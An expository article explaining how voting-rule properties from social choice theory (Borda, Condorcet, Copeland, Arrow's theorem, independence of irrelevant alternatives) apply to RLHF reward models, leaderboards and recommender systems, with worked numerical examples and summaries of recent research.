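# Manipulation, clones and irrelevant alternatives when AI systems aggregate preferences by voting rules

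## Where AI systems hold elections

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group whose members disagree can reach one decision. Its oldest dispute, between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France, was about how to pick a winner from more than two candidates, and the field still uses the vocabulary of elections. AI systems now make decisions of the same form. People disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and a developer has to train the chatbot towards one of them. Members of a household rate the same films differently, and a recommender system has to suggest something. The procedure that turns such disagreement into a single ranking or choice is a voting rule, whether or not its designers call it one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) counts learned auctions, ranking models and the training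 of language models on human preferences among the systems that work this way, often without explicit scrutiny of the rule.

Voting rules have well-known weaknesses. Under many of them, a candidate can lose because a similar one joins the race, a committee chair can steer the outcome by choosing the order of votes, and a voter can get a better result by lying about their preferences. An AI system built on such a rule may have the same weaknesses. To what extent it does is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

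### The four parts of an election

In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, an election has voters, candidates (here "options"), ballots and a voting method. A ballot may name one option, rank all of them or give each a grade. The method, or rule, is a function from every possible collection of ballots to a group decision, which may be one winner, several tied winners or a complete ranking. The same parts turn up in quite different AI settings:

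| Setting | Voters | Options | Ballots | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot | Labelers: people or models whose comparisons serve as votes | Answers to a prompt | "This answer is better than that one" | Fit a score to each answer |
| Model leaderboard | Visitors to a website | Competing chatbots | A preference between two chatbots' answers | Fit a score to each chatbot |
| Film night | Members of the group | Films | Ratings | Average the ratings, or go by the lowest |
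| An agent's next action | People, or moral theories | Actions open to the agent | Rankings or scores | Weighted vote or weighted sum |

The list of options is partly a design choice. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observe that a chatbot's options could be the few answers that labelers see, all the answers anyone could write, or probability distributions over answers, since language models already respond at random. They also suggest that ethical principles could serve as voters that rank an AI system's outputs, much as some philosophers of science treat theoretical virtues as voters on rival theories. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares answers using written principles, already comes close to this.

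*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how chatbot training still differs from a political election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. A prompt has infinitely many possible answers, each labeler sees a few pairs of answers, and a few labelers see each answer. Training must also produce a function that can score answers nobody has seen yet. Because of these differences, theorems about elections need checking before they are applied to chatbots.

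### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose that 21 labelers each rank four answers to a prompt. The numbers are from *Voting Methods*:

| Labelers | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality counts first places only. A has eight of them and wins, although 13 of the 21 labelers put A last.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. With four options, the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0. B has seven first places, nine second places and five third places, so it scores 3×7 + 2×9 + 1×5 = 44 points, the highest total. Counting head-to-head wins gives the same number, since 13 labelers prefer B to A, 10 prefer B to C and all 21 prefer B to D. B therefore wins 44 of its 63 individual comparisons, an average win rate of 70 percent. When every pair counts equally,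 ranking by Borda score and ranking by average win rate give the same order.

Pairwise majority compares options two at a time, and the option that more voters rank higher wins. An option that beats every other option is the Condorcet winner. Here that is C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Copeland rule ranks options by the number of these contests they win, so a Condorcet winner always comes first if there is one.

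| Option | First places | Borda score | Pairwise contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | **44** | 2 |
| C | 6 | 38 | **3** |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Hardly anyone would defend A, but the argument between B and C is as old as the field and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still open. Condorcet's followers care how many contests an option wins, while Borda's care how large the margins are. B's six-point lead is due entirely to D, which every labeler ranks below B but only 14 rank below C. B and C do equally well against A, and B loses to C by a single vote. One can take the lead as a sign of B's broad appeal, or as an accident of D's being on the list, since C would lead B by 24 points to 23 if D were removed from every ballot.

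A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each labeler's ranking is consistent. Copeland and Borda both give a three-way tie in this case. One proposed solution is a maximal lottery, a rule that picks the winner at random from a suitable distribution.

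### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Chatbot developers mostly collect votes on pairs of answers and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the stages that make a language model useful after it has learned to predict text. Other stages teach the format of instructions or reward answers that a program can check. RLHF is the main method for training style and preferences too subtle to specify.

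The method has three steps and starts with a model that can already follow instructions. First, labelers see a prompt with two answers, often sampled from the model itself, and mark the better one.

The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer *y* a single score *r(y)* meant to reflect the labelers' preferences. The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

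$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the chances the same. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The penalty grows as the reward model scores the rejected answer further above the preferred one.

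Finally, the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point, where the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)). Here r(y) is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. A small error in the scores can become a large one in the chatbot's behavior. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by only 0.1, the better-scoring one ends up with 73 percent of their joint probability when β is 10, and more than 99 percent when β is 50.

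Nobody in this pipeline has to pick a voting rule, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score to be measured, that labelers are interchangeable, and that disagreement among them is noise. If 60 percent of labelers prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a tactful one, the fitted gap is about 0.4 points. The gap would be the same if they all preferred the blunt answer but each pressed the wrong button 40 percent of the time. When the disagreement is real, though, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election, and under idealized conditions the reward model ranks answers exactly by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the labels on each pair to the majority's verdict, which changes the rule to Copeland's. With the 21 ballots above, this step would put C first instead of B.

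### A voting rule chosen in the open

Some designers do choose their rule deliberately. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and a fifth of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations. The nonprofit wanted software that would recommend recipients and balance need against driving distance.

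The voters were staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. They could not practically vote on every donation, so each of them trained a model to vote in their place. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated charities should get a donation, based on facts such as travel time, the poverty rate in the clients' neighborhood and the number of weeks since the last delivery. Lee and colleagues fitted a scoring model to each person's answers, similar to the Bradley-Terry model but with normally distributed noise. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who later chose between the two versions, ten chose the fitted model.

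When a donation comes in, each of the 23 models ranks all eligible charities and a Borda count merges the rankings. The votes have different weights, as participants thought they should. The average of their proposals gave staff 46 percent of the voting power, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve charities and makes the decision.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and tolerates errors in the fitted models. Procaccia (2026), one of the designers, explains this tolerance informally in a Harvard lecture, saying that if the true Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, noise in the predicted rankings is unlikely to swap them. In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when all recipients get the same number of donations and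 100 when one gets everything, was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the dispatchers. The median trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles against 6.15. These figures support the system as a whole but are little evidence for the Borda count in particular, because the algorithm was compared with human dispatchers and random choice, not with another voting rule. Tolerating noisy ballots also doesn't protect the system when the list of charities itself changes.

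### Four ways to move the result

Anyone who controls part of an election can change its result, on purpose or not. The 21 ballots above show that a small change to the election can be enough.

One way is to add, remove or copy options. Removing D was enough to turn a Borda win for B into a win for C. In chatbot training, the developer decides which answers go to the labelers. On a leaderboard, a competitor may be able to enter several versions of one model. A chatbot also affects the list of options when its own samples serve as the options, and accidental copies are likely. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, so one answer can appear in many paraphrases, and the number of paraphrases reflects the sampling as much as anyone's preference.

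Changing which pairs voters compare, and in what order, can also change the winner, even when the four answers and the voters' preferences stay the same. If voters never compare B with D, B's average win rate over its remaining contests drops from 70 to 55 percent, and C takes the lead with 60 percent. This power lies mainly with the developer or the operator of the leaderboard, who may use it without noticing. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of labeling pipelines that happen to oversample long or controversial answers and so change the implicit voting rule.

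Voters control the ballots. In the example, six labelers rank C first and B second. If four of them falsely rank B last, B's Borda score falls from 44 to 36 and C wins with 38. A labeler could do this, as could a user who rates answers, a competitor's employee voting on a leaderboard, or a language model that serves as a labeler. Online, one person may also vote through several accounts, a problem that Conitzer and colleagues raise. Ballots also contain errors that aren't strategic, for instance when labelers get tired late in a long session.

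The last way is to change the question's wording, its format or the criterion it names. B loses to C by a single vote, so a rewording that changed one labeler's honest answer would make B the Condorcet winner. Developers write the instructions for labelers, users write the prompts on a leaderboard, and a chatbot that asks for feedback words its own question. Lee and colleagues found an unplanned case at 412 Food Rescue. When one of its decision-makers compared concrete pairs of charities, she thought of day-to-day operations and gave weight to travel time. When she wrote general scoring rules for the same kind of decision, she favored income and poverty. She was shown both resulting models and kept the one built from her comparisons, because she judged travel time and the date of the last donation to matter most in practice.

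## Why fitting a reward model resembles a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in RLHF ranks answers as a Borda count would. They assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random, and can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. One answer then gets a higher score than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

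### From the fit to the average win rate

The proof is short, and the version here follows Halpern and colleagues. Take a single pair of answers, *y* and *z*. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of labelers who prefer *y*, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) be the share that the model predicts when *y*'s score exceeds *z*'s by *d*. The average penalty on this pair is

$$-P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(d) - (1-P(y \succ z))\log\sigma(-d)$$

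The slope of the loss as *y*'s score rises is σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted share of comparisons that *y* wins against *z* minus the actual share. If *y* were the only answer compared with *z*, the best fit would make the two shares equal.

But *y* has one score and many opponents, and raising that score changes the predictions for all of them at once. The total penalty is lowest when the errors cancel:

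$$\sum_{z \neq y}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\right] = 0$$

So *y*'s predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. To compare two answers, count each answer's contest with itself as a tie, which adds one half to both sides. The average prediction for an answer with score *t* is then

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\sigma(t-r(z))$$

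where *m* is the number of answers and the sum runs over all of them. This function is the same for every answer, and it always increases with *t*. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher fitted score, and the reverse. If the developer draws some answers more often than others, those opponents simply count for more in the average.

Fitting the model to the 21 ballots from the earlier example gives scores of 1.25 for B, 0.93 for C, 0.21 for A and 0 for D. This is the Borda order. The predictions for B's contests look like this:

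| Contest | Labelers who prefer B | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 62% | 74% |
| B against C | 48% | 58% |
| B against D | 100% | 78% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

All three predictions are off by at least ten points, but their average is right. The model even predicts that B beats C, although the labelers narrowly prefer C.

When one answer beats all the others unanimously, its best-fitting score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite and leaves their order unchanged.

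The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues find the equality between predicted and actual win rates in the work of Zermelo, and later in that of Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech. These earlier authors all assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model. The survey credits Anderson and colleagues with the statement closest to the modern one. The theorem is useful for chatbots because it holds without this assumption. The fitted rewards follow the Borda order even when labelers disagree in ways that a Bradley-Terry model can't represent.

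### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the labeler's identity. Others are the criterion the labeler applied, information only the labeler had, and momentary lapses of judgment. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer has to average over all of this, and the theorem gives the form of that average.

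Their example is a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Suppose that 80 percent of the customers come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while for the other customers it may decide whether they can afford college. With invented utilities, the case looks like this:

| Answer | Utility to high-income users (80%) | Utility to low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Average win rate |
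|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 6 | 6 | **90%** |
| Pell Grant information | 5 | 20 | **8** | 60% |
| Vague encouragement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Pell Grant information has the highest average utility, but essay tips win 80 percent of the direct comparisons and get the highest fitted score. Raising low-income users' utility for Pell Grant information from 20 to 200 would not change the comparisons or the fitted scores, because those users already rank it first. In effect, a Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile on that person's own list.

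Majority voting would make the same choice here, so the example shows a problem with comparisons in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which Borda alone picks the wrong answer. One answer is worth 10 to 60 percent of people and nothing to the rest. Another is worth 3 to 90 percent of people and 1 to the remaining 10 percent, all of whom get nothing from the 10-point answer. A filler answer is worth 2 to everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair. Yet the 3-point answer has an average win rate of 65 percent and the 10-point answer only 60, because 90 percent of people prefer the 3-point answer to the filler. The filler raises the 3-point answer's Borda score, as D raised B's in the 21 ballots.

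Whether this is a defect depends on what we want from the average. A rule that gives full weight to intense preferences helps the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and report the standard criticism that this rewards blandness. Borda also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

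Switching to another rule that uses only comparisons would not reliably recover average utility either. Suppose half of a population values answer *b* 3 points more than *a*, and the other half values it 1 point less than *a*. On average, *b* is better by 1 point. In another population, half value *b* 1 point more than *a* and half value it 3 points less, so *a* is better by 1 point on average. Both populations split evenly between the two answers, so no rule can distinguish them using only comparisons, however many are collected.

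The Borda order matches the order by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on the noise. In the Pell Grant case, the distributions differ because only one of the three answers divides the users.

### A test with two labeling criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in a language model using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Labelers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers in one part of the dataset, and the less harmful one in the other. A reward model trained on both parts receives no information about which criterion the labeler used for a given label.

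The reward models could initially infer the labeling criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, into three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful, "jailbroken" answer.

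| Labels used in training | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the jailbroken answer higher in 47 pairs, and the harmlessness model did so in 7. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers, so it is not a usable alternative. The experiment is good evidence that combining two criteria in one score can trade safety for helpfulness without anyone having decided how much safety to give up.

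The experiment is much weaker evidence about Borda in particular. The researchers did not apply another voting rule to the same labels, and almost any method that fits one score to an even mixture of criteria might fall between the two single-criterion models. They also made the problem harder than it was in the original data by removing the clue in the prompts. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot against them.

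The experiment also suggests that the labels contained information that the single score lost. The researchers trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, wide where the labels conflict. When answers were ranked by average score, one of these models favored the jailbroken answer in 32.1 percent of pairs. Ranking by the lowest percentile of the distribution instead, which penalizes answers with conflicting labels, cut this to 13.4 percent and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 percent.

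### Majority labels and single labels

The derivation also explains why Copeland's rule appears when a developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's verdict. Every P(y ≻ z) is then 1 or 0, so an answer's average win rate becomes the share of contests it wins. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when every labeler ranks all the answers, this version puts any Condorcet winner first and never reverses a unanimous preference. If the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking, as they do for the 21 ballots, the best-fitting gaps between scores grow without limit unless training penalizes large scores or stops early.

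Majority labels require several labelers per pair, but developers usually pay for only one. Xiao and colleagues argue that using only one has a benefit. They assume that exactly one labeler judges each pair of answers to a prompt, though different labelers may judge different pairs. Every label is then already 1 or 0, so standard fitting ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. It therefore finds the Condorcet winner if the labels contain one, and reproduces the majority ranking if there is one. They use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count fails these tests, and they call the agreement "largely incidental", a by-product of labeling costs.

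This explanation is weaker than it looks because each pair's majority consists of a single labeler. Suppose that, for each of the six pairs in the 21-ballot example, one labeler drawn at random decides the contest. C, the Condorcet winner among all 21, wins all three of its contests in only 22 percent of such draws, while B wins all three of its contests in 29 percent. On average B wins 2.10 contests and C wins 1.81, which are their Borda scores divided by 21. The fit therefore matches the recorded labels, but those labels are a noisy Borda count of the labeler population. Collecting one label per pair over many similar prompts would reduce the noise and again produce the Borda result rather than the Copeland one.

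With single labels, the scores can also fail to reflect a unanimous preference, which never happens in a Borda count over complete rankings. If the labels are that *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, all three answers get the same score, even though the only label comparing *x* and *y* favors *x*.

### When answers cannot have independent scores

A real reward model must score answers that nobody has labeled, so it can't fit a separate score for each answer. A common design turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features, and computes the score from those. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, in which the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can produce scores that reverse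 a preference every labeler shares.

A small example shows how. It adapts a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two labelers care only about helpfulness and a third only about harmlessness. They compare four answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 40 | −20 | 0.87 |
| Y | 10 | −10 | 0.32 |
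| X | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X is more helpful and more harmless than W, so all three labelers prefer it, yet W gets the higher score. The fitted weights are about 0.011 for helpfulness and −0.021 for harmlessness, so the reward model penalizes harmlessness even though no labeler dislikes it.

The other comparisons cause this. Two out of three labelers prefer Z to Y, and two out of three prefer Y to W, so the two gaps in score should be similar. But Z is 30 points more helpful than Y, while Y is only 10 points more helpful than W. A weight on helpfulness large enough to separate Y from W would put Z too far ahead. A negative weight on harmlessness solves this because it raises Y above W without requiring a large weight on helpfulness. X and W score so close together that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. If the model could score each option freely, X would have tied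 with Y, since both have an average win rate of 56 percent, far above W's 22 percent.

Using majority labels does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that every rule that produces a weighted sum and uses only majority verdicts must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They also construct a more complicated rule that also produces a weighted sum but never does this.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily fix the error. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for two classes of model, one where the score can be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree, and one where it is the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. For each such class, they build a set of answers on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of current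 language models.

However, the construction needs more answers as the reward model becomes more flexible, from 8 against polynomials of degree 2 to 112 against degree 10. A reward model flexible enough to fit every answer in a given dataset separately would avoid the failure on that dataset. The constructions also prove only that the failure can happen and don't measure how often it does. The two answers ranked in the wrong order are nearly identical in these constructions, and many human labelers rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, because one answer could be worse than another by every principle and still get a higher score.

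Each answer can be drawn as a point in feature space, and each comparison as an arrow between two points. Long arrows, and arrows in directions that many comparisons share, have the most influence on the fit, which is why Z mattered more than X. For weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting respects every unanimous preference if the arrows cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two voters differ. Even coverage without equal length is not enough. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

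Even with such ideal data, the fitted reward model can disagree with the majority on some pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that matching the majority on every pair is desirable in that case, because a rule that did so would switch from one group's view to the other's when a 49 percent minority became a 51 percent majority.

There is another limit to what a more flexible reward model can fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into a part caused by features too coarse to tell answers apart and a part caused by preferences that no single score can express. Suppose that two thirds of labelers prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds *y* to *z*, and two thirds *z* to *x*. If the features of *x* and *z* are identical, the model must predict an even split between them. Richer features let the model tell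 *x* and *z* apart, but they also expose the cycle in the preferences, which no set of scores can fit.

In the experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with features of intermediate detail. This probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, and is not a reason in principle to keep features coarse. When richer features contain all the information in the coarser ones, a model can ignore the extra detail, so with unlimited data its best fit should not get worse. As features become richer, the reward model comes closer to scoring each option freely, and so to the Borda count.

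### How training magnifies small gaps

A ranking error matters only if it affects the chatbot. Training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·r(y)). Halpern and colleagues point out that the answers whose probability grows by the largest factor are therefore exactly those with the highest Borda scores.

In the 21-ballot example, the labelers narrowly prefer C to B, but the fitted reward model scores B 0.32 points higher. If the starting model produces both answers equally often, B gets 58 percent of their joint probability when β, the strength of training, is 1, and 96 percent when β is 10. The fitted scores reverse X and W by only a hundredth of a point, but when β is 50, the answer that every labeler likes less gets 62 percent of the pair's probability.

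The starting model can mask such an error until β is large enough. If it produced C a hundred times as often as B, C would still have 80 percent of their combined probability at β = 10, but B would have 86 percent at β = 20.

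## What "irrelevant alternatives" means, and when they matter

Training can turn a small gap between two scores into a near-certain choice, so the source of the gap matters. In the 21-ballot example, B outscores C only because of D, which no labeler ranks first. Social choice theorists call an option like D an irrelevant alternative, and they call the requirement that it make no difference "independence of irrelevant alternatives". At least three different conditions share this name, and an AI system can satisfy one while violating another.

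### Three conditions with one name

The economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition concerns how a group's ranking of a fixed list of options may change when the ballots change. If no voter changes how they rank *x* and *y* relative to each other, the group's order of *x* and *y* must stay the same, however else the ballots change.

Luce's independence, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, is about a single person who chooses partly at random. If this person picks *x* twice as often as *y* when only those two are available, they must still pick *x* twice as often as *y* when a third option is added.

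The remaining condition, which we call the removal condition, requires that a winner still win if we delete losing options. John Nash used a condition of this kind in his 1950 theory of bargaining.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | Voters' opinions of other options | The group's order of *x* and *y* |
| Luce's independence | The options on offer to one chooser | The ratio of the probabilities of *x* and *y* |
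| Removal condition | Losing options leave the list | The winner |

A reward model can satisfy two of these conditions and fail the third. If a developer fits the model once and then uses it to pick the best answer from a menu, deleting a low-scoring answer doesn't change the other scores, so the same answer wins and the removal condition holds. If the system instead picks answers at random with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is an answer's score, the ratio of two answers' probabilities depends only on their own scores, so Luce's independence also holds. Arrow's independence still fails, because each score depends on what the labelers thought of all the other answers in the training data.

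Conversely, an odder rule can meet Arrow's condition but change its winner when a losing option is removed. One such rule copies Ann's ranking when the list has three options and Ben's when it has two. On either list, the order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, as Arrow requires. But if Ann ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and Ben ranks *y*, *x*, *z*, then *x* wins from the full list and *y* wins once *z* is removed.

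With the reward model, removing a losing answer from the menu after fitting doesn't change the winner, but removing it from the comparisons before fitting can.

### Red, green and blue

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Five people rank three colors:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
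| 2 | Red, green, blue |
| 3 | Blue, red, green |

The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters rank blue first. Without green, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. Green has no real claim to win, since every voter ranks it below red.

Told this way, the example violates the removal condition. A small change to the ballots shows that it also violates Arrow's independence. If green stays on the list but red's two supporters move green from second place to last, blue has 8 points and red still has 7. The group's order of red and blue has flipped, even though no voter changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

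A reward model can also rank red above blue when green is included and below blue when it is not. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting score for red is 0.31 points above blue's. Without green, blue's score is 0.41 points above red's. Suppose the starting model produces red and blue equally often and β, the strength of training, is 10. After training, red has 95 percent of their joint probability if the training data included green. If the data did not include green, blue has 98 percent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed the same reversal in a model they trained.

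### What Arrow proved

Arrow's impossibility theorem limits the search for a ranking rule without this defect. With three or more options, no rule that turns voters' rankings into a group ranking has all four of the properties below. Their wording follows *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024), and the last column describes what a reward model would do without each property.

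| Premise | Requirement | A reward model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a ranking for every possible collection of ballots | Works only if some patterns of disagreement never occur |
| Pareto principle | If every voter prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y* | Can score an answer below one that every labeler likes less |
| Nondictatorship | No single voter's preferences always prevail | Follows one labeler and ignores the rest |
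| Arrow's independence | The group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how voters rank those two | Lets other answers affect the order of two |

A short argument with three voters shows why the premises clash, if we strengthen nondictatorship and require the rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike. By Arrow's independence, the group's order of two options then depends only on how the votes between them split. In the cyclic ballots from earlier, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by two votes to one. If a 2–1 lead always put an option ahead, or always put it behind, the group's ranking would run in a circle. A ranking can't be circular, so a 2–1 split must count as a tie.

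If the three ballots are instead A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B, then voters split 2–1 between A and B, so A and B tie. Voters also split 2–1 between B and C, so those two tie, and A must therefore tie with C. But all three voters prefer A to C, so the Pareto principle requires A to rank higher. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this result because it also rules out every unequal treatment of voters short of dictatorship.

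The theorem applies directly to a reward model, because giving each answer a single score always produces a complete and consistent ranking, which can't leave a cycle unresolved. Standard fitting violates Arrow's independence when each answer can have its own score, and it can also violate the Pareto principle when the score is a weighted sum of features. Comparing answers by pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's independence, but the results may be cyclic. A developer could defend that method by arguing that cycles won't occur for the prompts in question. They wouldn't occur, for instance, if the number of labelers were odd, all the answers could be placed on a line from blunt to tactful, and each labeler liked an answer less the further it was from their own ideal point.

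Arrow's theorem shows that some ballots make a rule go wrong, but not how often this happens. It also concerns rankings, and a chatbot that picks its answers at random does not strictly need a ranking. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues favor, use this freedom to assign probabilities to answers instead of ranking them.

### The case for counting green

Maskin thinks that Arrow's independence condition is too strong, and that an option like green should be able to affect the result, as it can under the Borda count. He accepts that the condition has a good purpose, which is to prevent spoilers. In an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Sixty percent prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump wins under plurality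 voting with 40 percent because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

On Maskin's view, green's place in the rankings is evidence of how strongly people feel, even though green takes no first places from blue. Red's two supporters put green between red and blue, which suggests that they see a wider gap between the two than blue's three supporters do, who put nothing between them.

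The inference assumes that, before seeing the ballots, an observer's expectations about how people value the options would stay the same if the options' names were swapped. Maskin proves that, under this assumption, the expected gap between *x* and *y* is larger when a third option lies between them than when it doesn't. Suppose each person's utilities for the three colors are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, a person's favorite is worth 0.75, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0.25. Red's supporters then prefer red to blue by 0.5 each, or 1 in total, while blue's supporters prefer blue to red by 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. Red is the better choice by this measure, despite losing the direct vote. If red's supporters instead rank green last, their total falls to 0.5 and blue is better. The Borda count picks the better color in both cases.

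Maskin objects to using ratings to learn about intensity. He argues that we can check a claimed ranking by offering the person the choice, but that no comparable test exists for a claimed intensity. People who give ratings also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options.

He therefore proposes a weaker independence condition. The group's order of *x* and *y* must be the same for two sets of ballots if every voter ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both *and* places the same number of other options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition, because each ballot adds to *x*'s lead over *y* by an amount that depends only on how many places separate them. Plurality and runoff voting violate it.

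Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with several other axioms. Most of these are hard to object to. The rule must work for all ballots, treat voters alike and options alike, and respond in the right direction when voters move an option up. A continuity axiom excludes rules that make an isolated exception for one exact division of the vote. The least familiar axiom, ranking consistency, requires that if several separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking also comes first when the groups vote together.

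Ranking consistency is necessary for the result, because Maskin describes a rule of Gendler's for three options that satisfies every other axiom and is not the Borda count. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies which other rules become possible when independence is weaker. The proof also assumes a continuum of infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding an axiom that the rule must not react too strongly to a small change in preferences.

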